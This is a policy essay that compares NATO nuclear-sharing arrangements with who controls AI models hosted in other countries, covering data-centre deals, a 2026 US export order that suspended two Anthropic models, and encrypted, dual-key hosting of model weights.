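American strategy in the 1950s relied on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than soldiers. In 1955 a NATO exercise simulated a nuclear war with more than five million West German casualties. In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. American nuclear weapons were already in West Germany, but the proposed troop cut worried Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, who wrote to Secretary of State Dulles that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States". According to Lanoszka,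 these fears help to explain why Adenauer joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop nuclear weapons.

Scholars disagree about why West Germany signed the NPT in 1969. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that reassurance was not enough and that Washington also had to threaten to abandon its ally. As Miller summarises the theory, an ally in a dangerous place can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it will want both a guarantee and a bomb. The protector must therefore threaten to leave if the ally builds a bomb and promise to stay if it does not. This works when the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces.

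Gerzhoy's key evidence is a conversation in February 1968. Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, told Rainer Barzel, an envoy of Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger, that a German bomb would tear the alliance apart. Rostow said West Germany would then face a very difficult period in which it "might well be destroyed".

Lanoszka doubts that this warning was decisive. West German leaders had already decided against an independent arsenal, and the Johnson administration had chosen patience and friendly persuasion. Barzel did not mention the threat in his memorandum to Kiesinger about the conversation. Economic pressure had also achieved little. West Germany had agreed in 1964 to offset the cost of American troops, largely by buying American arms, but in the first year it paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion it had promised.

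Kiesinger never signed the treaty, partly because his coalition was divided. Willy Brandt signed it on 28 November 1969, soon after becoming chancellor. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, which regarded the signature as a test of West German intentions. The United States and the Soviet Union had also made concessions, such as letting European inspectors check West German nuclear plants.

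Lanoszka explains the timing better than Gerzhoy does. But the book also quotes Kiesinger admitting that in the end nothing could be done against a superpower, and Egon Bahr, Brandt's adviser, warning about straining relations with "our protector". West Germany's dependence was so obvious that American officials did not need to repeat a threat. Lanoszka accepts that this diffuse pressure limited what West Germany could do, so the two disagree mostly about whether specific threats changed its policy.

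Miller, who largely accepts Gerzhoy's argument, points out that it leaves unclear what reassurance required. Johnson's decision to drop the Multilateral Force seems to have revived West German interest in the bomb, even though American troops and weapons stayed. Korda (2018) argues that guarantees alone or threats alone are likely to encourage an ally to hedge, keeping the option of a bomb open without building one.

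On both accounts, stationing nuclear weapons in West Germany did not settle the matter. An AI leader that kept the right to withdraw its models would probably face the same problem. It could threaten to withdraw them to discourage a host from developing a rival model, but each threat would give the host another reason to want one.

### What the hosts received

The hosts got a real part in the system, but the United States kept everything that would have made them nuclear powers.

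| | The host received | The United States kept |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Aircraft and missiles able to carry nuclear weapons | The warheads and their designs |
| Use | Training, and the power to keep its own crews on the ground | The unlocking codes and the power to start use |
| Information | What it needed for training and joint planning | Knowledge of how to build a weapon |
| Presence | American weapons and personnel on its soil | The decision to withdraw them |
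| If the alliance broke | Its own aircraft, bases and crews | Every nuclear part of the system |

Some of the items in the middle column have value even if there is no nuclear war. The F-35A can carry conventional weapons too, and by Alberque's count Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands have ordered a total of 201. Hosts take part in the Nuclear Planning Group, though so do other allies. The American units that guard the bombs give the United States a visible stake, because an attack on a base such as Volkel or Büchel would probably kill Americans.

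The last row has become harsher for the hosts. In 1960, as Sorg recounts, a single American officer might guard two nuclear-armed aircraft through an eight-hour shift, and could have reported an attempt to seize them only over a telephone line that the host's personnel controlled. A host that broke with Washington that year could perhaps have kept a few working weapons. Coded locks and underground vaults have since made this far less likely, so a host today would be left with aircraft and trained pilots but no bombs.

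This matters little as long as the host and the United States want the same thing. Their interests diverged sharply in three crises, all involving Turkey.

### The Jupiter missiles and the secret trade of 1962

The Jupiter missiles in Turkey were under one of the strongest forms of shared control NATO ever used. Seydi (2010) notes in *Turkish American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that NATO's supreme commander could launch them only with the consent of both the American and Turkish governments. But the agreement gave Turkey no comparable power to keep the missiles.

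On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, discussed a deal with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. The Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba under the deal. In return, the United States would promise not to invade the island and would remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey in "four or five months", according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. The Turkish government did not know about the deal. The two men did not discuss the Jupiters in Italy, but the United States removed those too.

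The Kennedy administration then had to persuade both hosts to give up the missiles without revealing the reason. Records published by the National Security Archive show that the administration approached them secretly over the following months, and that Italy had agreed by late January 1963, with some mixed feelings. The records include a report by Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, on Italian suspicions about the withdrawal. The State Department told its embassies to avoid any comparison with the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. It did not want officials to help press photographers, but it advised the hosts not to stop people from photographing the trucks, because too much mystery would attract attention.

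Kennedy also misled his predecessors. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* describes telephone calls recorded on 28 October in which he told Truman that the United States had rejected the Soviet demand about Turkey, and gave Eisenhower a similar account.

Losing the Jupiters did little military harm to Turkey. The missiles were inaccurate, slow to launch and easy to destroy, and Seydi argues that they were more likely to provoke an attack than to deter one. Washington offered the protection of Polaris missile submarines instead, and one submarine visited the Turkish port of Izmir. An Ankara newspaper reported the visit under the headline "Submarine Which Scares Soviets Is In Izmir". *Pot Pie Withdrawal*, a history of the removal, finds that the Turks resented being informed rather than consulted, but that extra aid and official attention prevented a serious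 rift.

The relationship therefore survived, although it helped that Turkey did not know about the trade. Turkey also lost some control, because it had held one of the two keys to each Jupiter missile, whereas the Polaris submarines belonged entirely to the United States and could leave at any time. Turkey's key had let it block a launch it opposed, but not an American decision to bargain the missiles away.

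### Greece and Turkey in 1974

NATO planned its nuclear arrangements for a war with the Soviet Union and had no good plan for a war between two countries that hosted the weapons. In July 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. Greece and Turkey came close to a general war while both had American nuclear weapons on their soil and aircraft assigned to deliver them.

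From the American point of view, custody worked. US forces reportedly took the bombs off alert aircraft in both countries and returned them to storage. As far as is publicly known, neither government tried to take one. Most of the weapons had coded locks by then, so a seized bomb would have been of little immediate use.

The hosts had less reason to be satisfied. Greece had accepted American weapons and the risks that came with them, but this did not persuade Washington to stop the Turkish invasion. In August the new civilian government in Athens withdrew Greek forces from NATO's integrated military command, and they stayed out until 1980. After the US Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey in February 1975, Turkey suspended American operations at most bases in the country that July, but it let Incirlik continue its NATO role.

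Neither Greece nor Turkey used the quarrel to get rid of the bombs. The United States kept nuclear weapons in Greece until 2001, according to Alberque, and still keeps them in Turkey. Both host governments apparently thought the weapons were worth having against the Soviet Union, even when they were furious with the United States. An ally's willingness to keep hosting is therefore poor evidence that it trusts the leader on other matters.

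### Incirlik during the coup attempt of 2016

American officials worried about nuclear weapons in Turkey almost from the start of the deployments in 1959, as documents from the National Security Archive show. The attempted coup of 15 July 2016 revived those worries. Rebel pilots flew fighter jets over Ankara and Istanbul, and tanker aircraft from Incirlik air base refuelled some of the jets. The authorities cut off the base's electricity, closed the airspace around it and arrested its Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, who had reportedly asked the Americans for asylum.

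About 50 American bombs were thought to be in the vaults at the time, and there is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach them. The locks, vaults and American guards would have made a quick theft difficult, and the plotters had more urgent goals. But while the airspace was closed, the United States could not have flown the bombs out without defying its host, even though it had custody of them.

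The episode did not end the deployment. After Turkey sent troops into northern Syria in October 2019, American officials reportedly reviewed plans to evacuate the bombs, but there is no sign that they acted on them. An evacuation would have suggested to Turkey's government and to Russia that the alliance was failing. The United States could present the removal of obsolete missiles in 1962 as modernisation, but it would have had more trouble explaining the removal of its last nuclear weapons from the country.

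Turkey's part in the mission had already shrunk by 2016. Alberque says Turkey stopped providing nuclear-capable aircraft in 1995, although Kristensen and colleagues still describe it as having a reserve role. Incirlik is now mainly a storage site for nuclear weapons, and Turkey gets the visible American stake without much of the training or responsibility.

### Demand for sharing in 2025 and 2026

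More countries want to take part even though hosts receive so little control. In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy 12 F-35As for the NATO nuclear mission. Britain's own nuclear weapons are all on submarines, so the aircraft would give it a second way to deliver a nuclear weapon without the cost of designing a new bomb. Britain is already a nuclear power without American bombs, so it presumably values the added option and the signal of commitment to NATO.

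Poland has repeatedly said it wants to join, and South Korean leaders have asked Washington about a similar arrangement, according to van Hooft. On 2 June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the United States was discussing with its allies whether to place nuclear weapons in more European countries, to make up for possible cuts in American conventional forces.

Alberque thinks the headline exaggerated the story, which also quoted a source saying no agreement was imminent. A new permanent host would need a stockpile agreement and an atomic cooperation agreement, which has to go through Congress. It would be much easier to certify more allied F-35As to carry American bombs without storing any bombs in the countries that own the aircraft. The present hosts and Britain own or have ordered 213 of these aircraft. Eight other allies on Alberque's list, including Canada and Romania, would bring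 the total to between 568 and 604. (Alberque's own total is higher because it counts Belgium twice.) Those allies would gain a part in the mission but not the visible stake that hosts have, because there would be no bombs or American guards on their soil.

The demand has grown while confidence in the United States has fallen. Van Hooft attributes the loss of confidence to American threats to leave NATO and to annex Greenland, which belongs to a NATO member. Van Hooft also cites the war against Iran, which Washington began without notifying its allies, and a 2026 defence strategy that ranks Europe third among American priorities. Under that strategy, the United States still promises nuclear protection but expects Europeans to provide most of their own conventional defence. If Lanoszka is right that allies judge that promise by the presence of American troops, extra nuclear bombs will be a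 weak substitute for troops who leave.

Part of the doubt predates any one president. Richard Betts, an American political scientist whom van Hooft cites, argued in 1987 that promises to use nuclear weapons for an ally lose their logic when two rivals can each destroy the other, because keeping them would mean starting a nuclear war. In *Nervous Allies and Trump* (2025), Betts returned to NATO's experience and to how control over the weapons affects allies' fears of abandonment and entrapment.

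Some analysts now expect allies to reconsider building their own nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Why Trump's Retreat from US Allies Could Have Nuclear Consequences* warns that an ally might start or revive a nuclear programme, or develop the ability to build a bomb quickly. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?*, returns to the question of German nuclear weapons, which Brandt's signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty seemed to settle more than half a century ago. Van Hooft thinks a rush to build bombs is unlikely because it would be hard to hide, but expects more countries to make technical preparations.

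The demand for American bombs shows that threatened governments value them, but it is weak evidence that the bombs deter attack. A country that fears Russia and has no nuclear weapons of its own has few alternatives, so it may reasonably prefer a doubtful guarantee to none. It may also want to host the weapons because their presence would make an American departure more visible and embarrassing.

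French offers of protection appeal to the same governments for a different reason. That protection does not depend on Washington, so it gives France's partners some insurance if the United States leaves. Macron's "forward deterrence" comes with a larger French arsenal and closer links between nuclear forces and conventional precision weapons, but it is not sharing in the strict sense. The partners would be relying on another country's president, and a future president might see the commitment differently.

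According to van Hooft, the most concrete response so far is that European and Asian countries are buying long-range conventional missiles and other precision weapons. These weapons are far less destructive than a nuclear bomb, but their owners can usually use them without another government's approval.

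## Who controls AI systems hosted in other countries today

American companies run AI services from data centres in allied and partner countries. When they announce these projects, they give precise figures for electricity and chips but say little about where the model weights will be stored or who could cut off the service.

A data centre must hold a copy of a model's weights at least while it is running the model. It does not need a copy if it only stores customers' files or forwards their requests to another country.

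### OpenAI in Abu Dhabi and Norway

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments unveiled plans for a ten-square-mile campus of AI data centres near Abu Dhabi. It would have five gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, the UAE's national AI company, would build the campus and operate it with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers may use the computing power, and the two governments promised stricter checks on customers. The UAE therefore has no automatic right to use the data centres, even though they are on its territory.

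OpenAI's share of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to start in 2026 and promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide (OpenAI, *Introducing Stargate UAE*). The UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's American data centres. According to the partners' joint announcement, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle operate it (SoftBank, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, 2025). G42 (2025) reported in October that its subsidiary Khazna is developing the site.

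OpenAI's announcement does not mention model weights. If the cluster runs OpenAI's models for Emirati users, copies of their weights must be in Abu Dhabi while the models run. But OpenAI could run its older models there and keep the newest ones in the United States.

Countries that host American bombs have long worried about becoming targets, and the UAE now has the same worry about data centres. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Their services were still disrupted in September. In April the Iranian armed forces named Stargate as a target and published a map showing it beside an air base that American aircraft use. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the UAE now plans to replace the single campus with smaller sites around the country,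 some of them underground and with their own air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan.

In Norway, OpenAI's plans changed for commercial reasons. In July 2025 OpenAI, the British data-centre company Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker announced Stargate Norway, a data centre near the Arctic town of Narvik that was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. OpenAI was to take about half of the capacity but never reached an agreement with Nscale. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent 30,000 additional chips at the site. OpenAI will now lease capacity there through Microsoft, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*.

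A country that hosts American bombs deals only with the US government, which decides whether they stay. In Norway, by contrast, the planned main customer of a data centre pulled out within nine months, and the companies settled the matter by contract.

### Microsoft's data centres in the UAE

Microsoft says it plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including $1.5 billion for a stake in G42. By late 2025 it had chips there equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 model. The US government had just licensed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more, on condition that it met strict security requirements.

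Microsoft received these licences and presented them as a step towards Emirati companies getting their own chips, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*. G42 later received American approval too, but it must run the chips under a compliance scheme that follows US Department of Commerce guidelines. The United States therefore has some control over who uses the chips even when an Emirati company has them.

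Microsoft says it uses its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as open-source models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models, so the statement, taken literally, means that Microsoft has loaded closed weights onto machines in the UAE. This is good evidence that closed models are already hosted abroad, but not proof, because a cloud company can accept a request in one country and process it in another. Microsoft also does not specify which versions it runs there.

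Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement in April 2024. Despite the name, it binds the two companies, which wrote it in close consultation with both governments. It covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers. The UAE Embassy describes these as binding standards in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

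The assurance agreement reassures the United States that American technology will not leak through the UAE. The published list of subjects it covers includes no promise to keep the service running. The agreement also gives the UAE no public commitment comparable to the one in Britain's Thor missile agreement, which required the United States to give notice before ending it.

### A service that runs without a connection

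Some governments want a system that keeps working even if the supplier's country cuts the connection. In February 2026, Microsoft expanded a version of its cloud software that runs entirely inside the customer's facilities (Microsoft 2026). One component, Foundry Local, can now run large AI models on the customer's own hardware with no outside connection. Microsoft decides which customers qualify for the large models.

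In this case the weights must be on the customer's premises, since the system cannot call a model anywhere else. They may not be frontier weights, because many large models are already free to download and Microsoft would reveal no secret by installing one. Google goes further and offers its closed Gemini models on its own disconnected system, so at least one leading developer is willing to put closed weights in a customer's building under technical protection.

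While the system is disconnected, Microsoft cannot send it a command to stop. The customer still depends on Microsoft for new models and repairs. It also depends on American chip designers, because Foundry Local supports racks with Nvidia and AMD chips, according to ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials*. If the software's licence or key must be renewed periodically, Microsoft could also shut the system down by refusing to renew it.

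### Who controls each part

The table compares the four arrangements. "Unclear" means that the companies did not make the point clear in their announcements. Most of the entries on updates, logs and switching off are inferences from who operates the system.

| | Stargate UAE | Microsoft in the UAE | Narvik, Norway | Microsoft's disconnected service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Khazna, part of G42 | Microsoft | Nscale | Customer |
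| Chips | Unclear | Microsoft | Nscale, which rents them to Microsoft | Customer |
| Weights | OpenAI | The developer of each model | OpenAI, for its own models | The developer, with a copy on the customer's premises |
| Keys to the weights | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Updates | OpenAI | Microsoft and the developers | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft supplies them and the customer installs them |
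| Logs of use | Probably OpenAI and Oracle | Probably Microsoft | Probably Microsoft and OpenAI | Customer |
| Usage rules | OpenAI, with US–UAE checks on customers | Microsoft, the developers and US export licences | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft's contract, which the customer largely polices itself |
| Who can switch it off | OpenAI, Oracle, the US government through them, and the UAE | Microsoft, the developers, the US government through them, and the UAE | Nscale, Microsoft, OpenAI, the US government through the American firms, and Norway | Customer, and perhaps Microsoft by refusing to renew a licence |

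In the first three arrangements, the host country has only negative control, meaning it can stop the service but cannot make it run. The American side can also stop it, possibly with an order to just one of the several companies involved.

The disconnected service is the only one that would probably keep running for a while after a dispute. Suppliers also have the most reason to withhold their best models from it.

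The row on keys is the least satisfactory. Companies advertise that customers can hold the encryption keys to their own data, which protects their documents from the supplier. Protecting the model's weights from the customer would require a separate set of keys, and whoever holds those keys decides whether the model can start.

### What "sovereign" products change

Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) reviewed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments as sovereignty, along with products from many smaller companies. Their paper, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found that the big companies' offers give countries more control over data and computing but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" the countries' dependence.

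They describe three kinds of sovereign cloud:

- **The American company runs it.** The company adds controls that keep data in the country. Microsoft, for example, lets customers store the keys to their data elsewhere and withdraw them at any time.
- **A local company runs it with American technology.** In France, a company majority-owned by the defence group Thales uses Google's cloud, and a French joint venture called Bleu uses Microsoft's. Amazon's European version is similar, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries and staffs it with EU residents.
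- **It runs with no connection to the supplier.** Defence and intelligence agencies are the main customers, and many of these systems are secret.

Having a local company run the service can make it harder for a foreign court to demand data. It does less to guarantee that the service will continue, because the local company still needs the American supplier's software. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an implicit admission that the United States could issue one.

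OpenAI and Nvidia create different kinds of dependence. By June 2026 OpenAI had 18 national partnerships, about half of them linked to Stargate data centres and six only about education. It sells access to models that customers cannot inspect or retrain independently. Nvidia has helped set up what it calls "AI factories" in 25 countries. It also publishes the weights of some models, so a country can own the whole system, but switching to another chip supplier later would be expensive.

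The review relies on public announcements and counts only projects that companies market as sovereign, so it may miss less publicized deals with better terms. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all funded HAI, and one of the review's four authors advises Google. These ties are more likely to have softened the review's criticism than to have caused it.

The Stanford team recommends that governments make more use of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A country would still need chips to run them. Chinese companies already sell computers bundled with open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and Huawei and iFlytek advertise sales of one such product to nearly 70 countries, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. A government that thinks American terms are too restrictive can therefore get a model it controls, but it will depend on China for the hardware.

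### Why Washington might prefer services to hardware sales

The US government also wants to spread American AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, models, applications and security, and the government gives the ones it selects financing, faster export licences and diplomatic help. The Department of Commerce was supposed to invite proposals by October 2025 but was months behind by early 2026.

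The order did not make clear whether "exporting" AI meant selling foreign customers the machines or selling them a service that Americans operate. IFP advised the Department of Commerce to include services explicitly and preferably to favour them. It gave four reasons:

- A company can often offer a service from an existing data centre, whereas a new one can take years to build.
- Customers can start small and expand.
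- Subscriptions bring in money repeatedly and make it harder for Chinese competitors to win the customer.
- The American operator can check who its customers are, keep records of how they use the chips, and revoke access.

The security argument for selling AI services instead of chips is strongest for countries that the United States does not fully trust. Once the United States sells chips outright, it has little control over who uses them or where they go next. IFP therefore makes its strongest claims for services only about countries that are not close American allies. To ease concerns about sovereignty, IFP suggests placing the data centres inside the customer's country and using chips that keep data encrypted during processing.

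The power to revoke access benefits only the supplier. IFP warns that governments may buy American AI but keep it out of critical operations if they fear that Washington will use it against them. The program then loses much of its purpose, since a country that uses a model only for unimportant tasks can easily replace it. NATO's host countries accepted a similar American power over the bombs, but they did not rely on the bombs every day.

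Public money is unlikely to overcome this reluctance. The two main American financing agencies have about $305 billion to lend over six years for projects of every kind, while the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026. The US government influences AI hosted abroad mainly through its power to license chips and, since June 2026, its claim to control access to models.

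### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, had two new models that June. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had the same underlying abilities with fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair security flaws in software. The US government intervened three days after Fable 5 became public, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*.

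At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

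The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and use its full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence.

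Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and the order ended that access within days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber defences of American allies around the world. These allies had done nothing to provoke it, just as Turkey had done nothing to provoke the loss of its Jupiter missiles, but the Kennedy administration at least took months to seek Turkey's agreement.

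A supplier's promise to fight such an order in court would have helped little, because a company with 90 minutes to comply has to shut the service down first and sue afterwards.

### The exemption, the lifting and the allies' reaction

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, and included foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). No foreign government was among them, and Fable 5 remained offline. In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again "should circumstances change".

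The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to a wider group that included international partners. In return, Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test new frontier models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate the severity of bypasses of a model's safeguards.

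The allies had no formal part in any of these decisions. They had discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at a G7 summit in mid-June, but the settlement was between Washington and one company. European governments and institutions had been asking for access to Mythos for months, and at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* describes their frustration before the alliance met in July. An official expected the summit's closing statement to mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who once led NATO's cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not alienate them over access.

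Anthropic's poor relations with the Trump administration may have made matters worse. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But in late June OpenAI also limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request. An ally that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would still have depended on decisions in Washington.

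### The legal theory behind the order

American export law normally controls objects, software and technical information that leave the country. The Department of Commerce can also send a company an "is informed" letter, saying that it needs a licence for particular transactions even if the published rules do not require one. The order of 12 June was such a letter. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds for it.

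A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the US Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

To apply these rules to Fable and Mythos, the department had to extend them in three ways.

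The letter treated the model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, but the letter did not identify that item.

The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the user never receives the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had concluded that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to treat mere use as an export.

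Finally, the department used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict every foreigner. This is hard to justify for a Danish hospital or a Canadian start-up, unless the department believed that Anthropic could not reliably stop Chinese and Russian agents from posing as ordinary customers.

The claim about remote use looks the weakest. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power, although legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that already exists. The department's concern still has some logic. If a model can find an unknown flaw and write the code to exploit it, a hostile user gets most of the benefit from the model's answers, without needing the weights.

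No court ruled on the order. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn it but dropped the case after the models became available again. The congressional *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked the department to list every power it was relying on. The department has withdrawn the order, but no court ruling prevents it from issuing another.

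### Whether a copy in the host country would have stayed on

A government might hope to avoid such a shutdown by hosting the model on its own soil. The weights would already be in the country, so Anthropic would not need to export anything for the model to keep answering questions in Abu Dhabi, for example.

The order's wording closes most of this gap. It required a licence for any "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)". In export law, an in-country transfer is a change in who uses an item, or for what purpose, within one foreign country. The department also regarded giving a foreigner access to the model as a controlled release. On that reading, an Emirati official would need a licence whether using a copy in Abu Dhabi or connecting to a computer in Virginia.

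The effect would have depended on who was running the copy:

| Arrangement | Whether the order would have applied | Probable result for the host |
|---|---|---|
| API access from the United States | Yes | Service stops, as it did |
| Copy in the host country, run by Anthropic | Yes | Service stops |
| Copy in the host country, run by another American company | Probably, through Anthropic or a second letter | Service stops, perhaps a little later |
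| Disconnected copy that needs keys from the supplier | To new keys, users and updates | Service continues until the next key is due |
| Usable copy in the host's possession | To further help from Anthropic | Service continues without updates |

A host might have had a legal argument if another company, such as Microsoft, ran the copy. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, and existing customers in Abu Dhabi could have said that their use hadn't changed, so there was no new transfer. This argument would probably have gained them little time, because Anthropic could have told Microsoft to stop and the department could have sent Microsoft its own letter. An American company with thousands of other export licences at stake would have been unlikely to keep serving the model while the meaning of "transfer" was in dispute.

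The exemption of 26 June would not have helped either, because it restored only Mythos 5, and only to American organisations. A hosted copy serving the Emirati government would probably have been off for the full 18 days. The UAE could have kept its data, building and chips during that time, but it could not have run the model unless it was able to start it without the supplier's permission.

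## Whether model weights can be put under a dual key

The leader can encrypt the weights, scrambling them so that only someone with a secret number, the key, can turn them back into a working model. A host without the key cannot use the model, even if the file is on its own soil, so the leader can ship the file abroad and decide separately whether to release the key.

The difficulty starts once the key arrives, because the readable weights then have to sit inside a machine in the host's building. The usual answer is confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps the weights in a sealed part of memory that even the machine's administrators cannot open. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed report of the machine's equipment and running software, which the leader can check remotely before sending the key.

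### From an encrypted file to a running model

Nvidia markets this arrangement to AI developers who want to install closed models on customers' premises without giving the weights away. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a guide that the company updated in June 2026, divides the procedure into twelve steps. Suppose that the leader's firm supplies the model and controls the key, while the host government owns the building and runs the machines. The procedure then comes down to this:

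1. The leader's firm encrypts the weights, signs the software that will run them and sets the conditions for releasing the key. It can withhold the model at this stage, and the host can decline to take it.
2. The host's operators load the encrypted file and start a protected virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within the computer. The leader cannot make them do so.
3. The processor and the AI chips record what software they have loaded and sign the result. The report includes a fresh random number from the leader's side, so the host cannot submit an old one. The chip makers could block this step by revoking the certificates behind the signatures. Nvidia and Intel are American companies, so Washington might be able to order that.
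4. The leader's key service compares the report with a list of approved hardware and software. It sends no key if the firmware is unfamiliar or a security feature is off. The leader can also refuse for political reasons, and the host can cut the connection.
5. The key reaches the protected memory, the software decrypts the weights, and the model starts to answer requests. The host can stop it at any time by switching off the power.

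Nvidia's procedure ends there. A leader that wanted the option to withdraw the model would add a sixth step, in which the software shuts down if the leader has not renewed the permission before it expires.

The host gets some protection too. According to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's supplier has no access to the customer's stored data or logs, and the customer's operators have no access to readable weights or keys. But the supplier provides the software, and a malicious program could leak the host's data from inside the protected memory. As a remedy, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, suggests that each party read the program's source code, build its own copy and check that the result matches the one in use.

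Repairs are more awkward, because a host could fix a serious fault within an hour and then have to wait for permission from abroad to turn the model back on. Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows operators to relaunch a machine in an emergency, but does not give them unencrypted keys. If the repair changes anything the attestation covers, the key service will not release the key until someone approves the new version.

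### Splitting the key between two states

So far only the leader has a key, though the host can switch off the power. The two states could instead split the key so that the model won't start unless both supply their parts, much as a Thor missile launch needed both a British and an American officer.

The mathematics is simple. Let K be the key, a string of ones and zeros, and let A be a random string of the same length. Compare them digit by digit and write a new string B, with a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they match. With ⊕ as the symbol for this operation:

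B = K ⊕ A, and therefore A ⊕ B = K

For example, if the key K is 1011 and A is 0110, then B is 1101, and combining A with B gives K again. The leader keeps A and the host keeps B. To someone who has only B, every possible key is equally likely, so a faster computer would not help them find K. A real key would be much longer, typically 256 binary digits.

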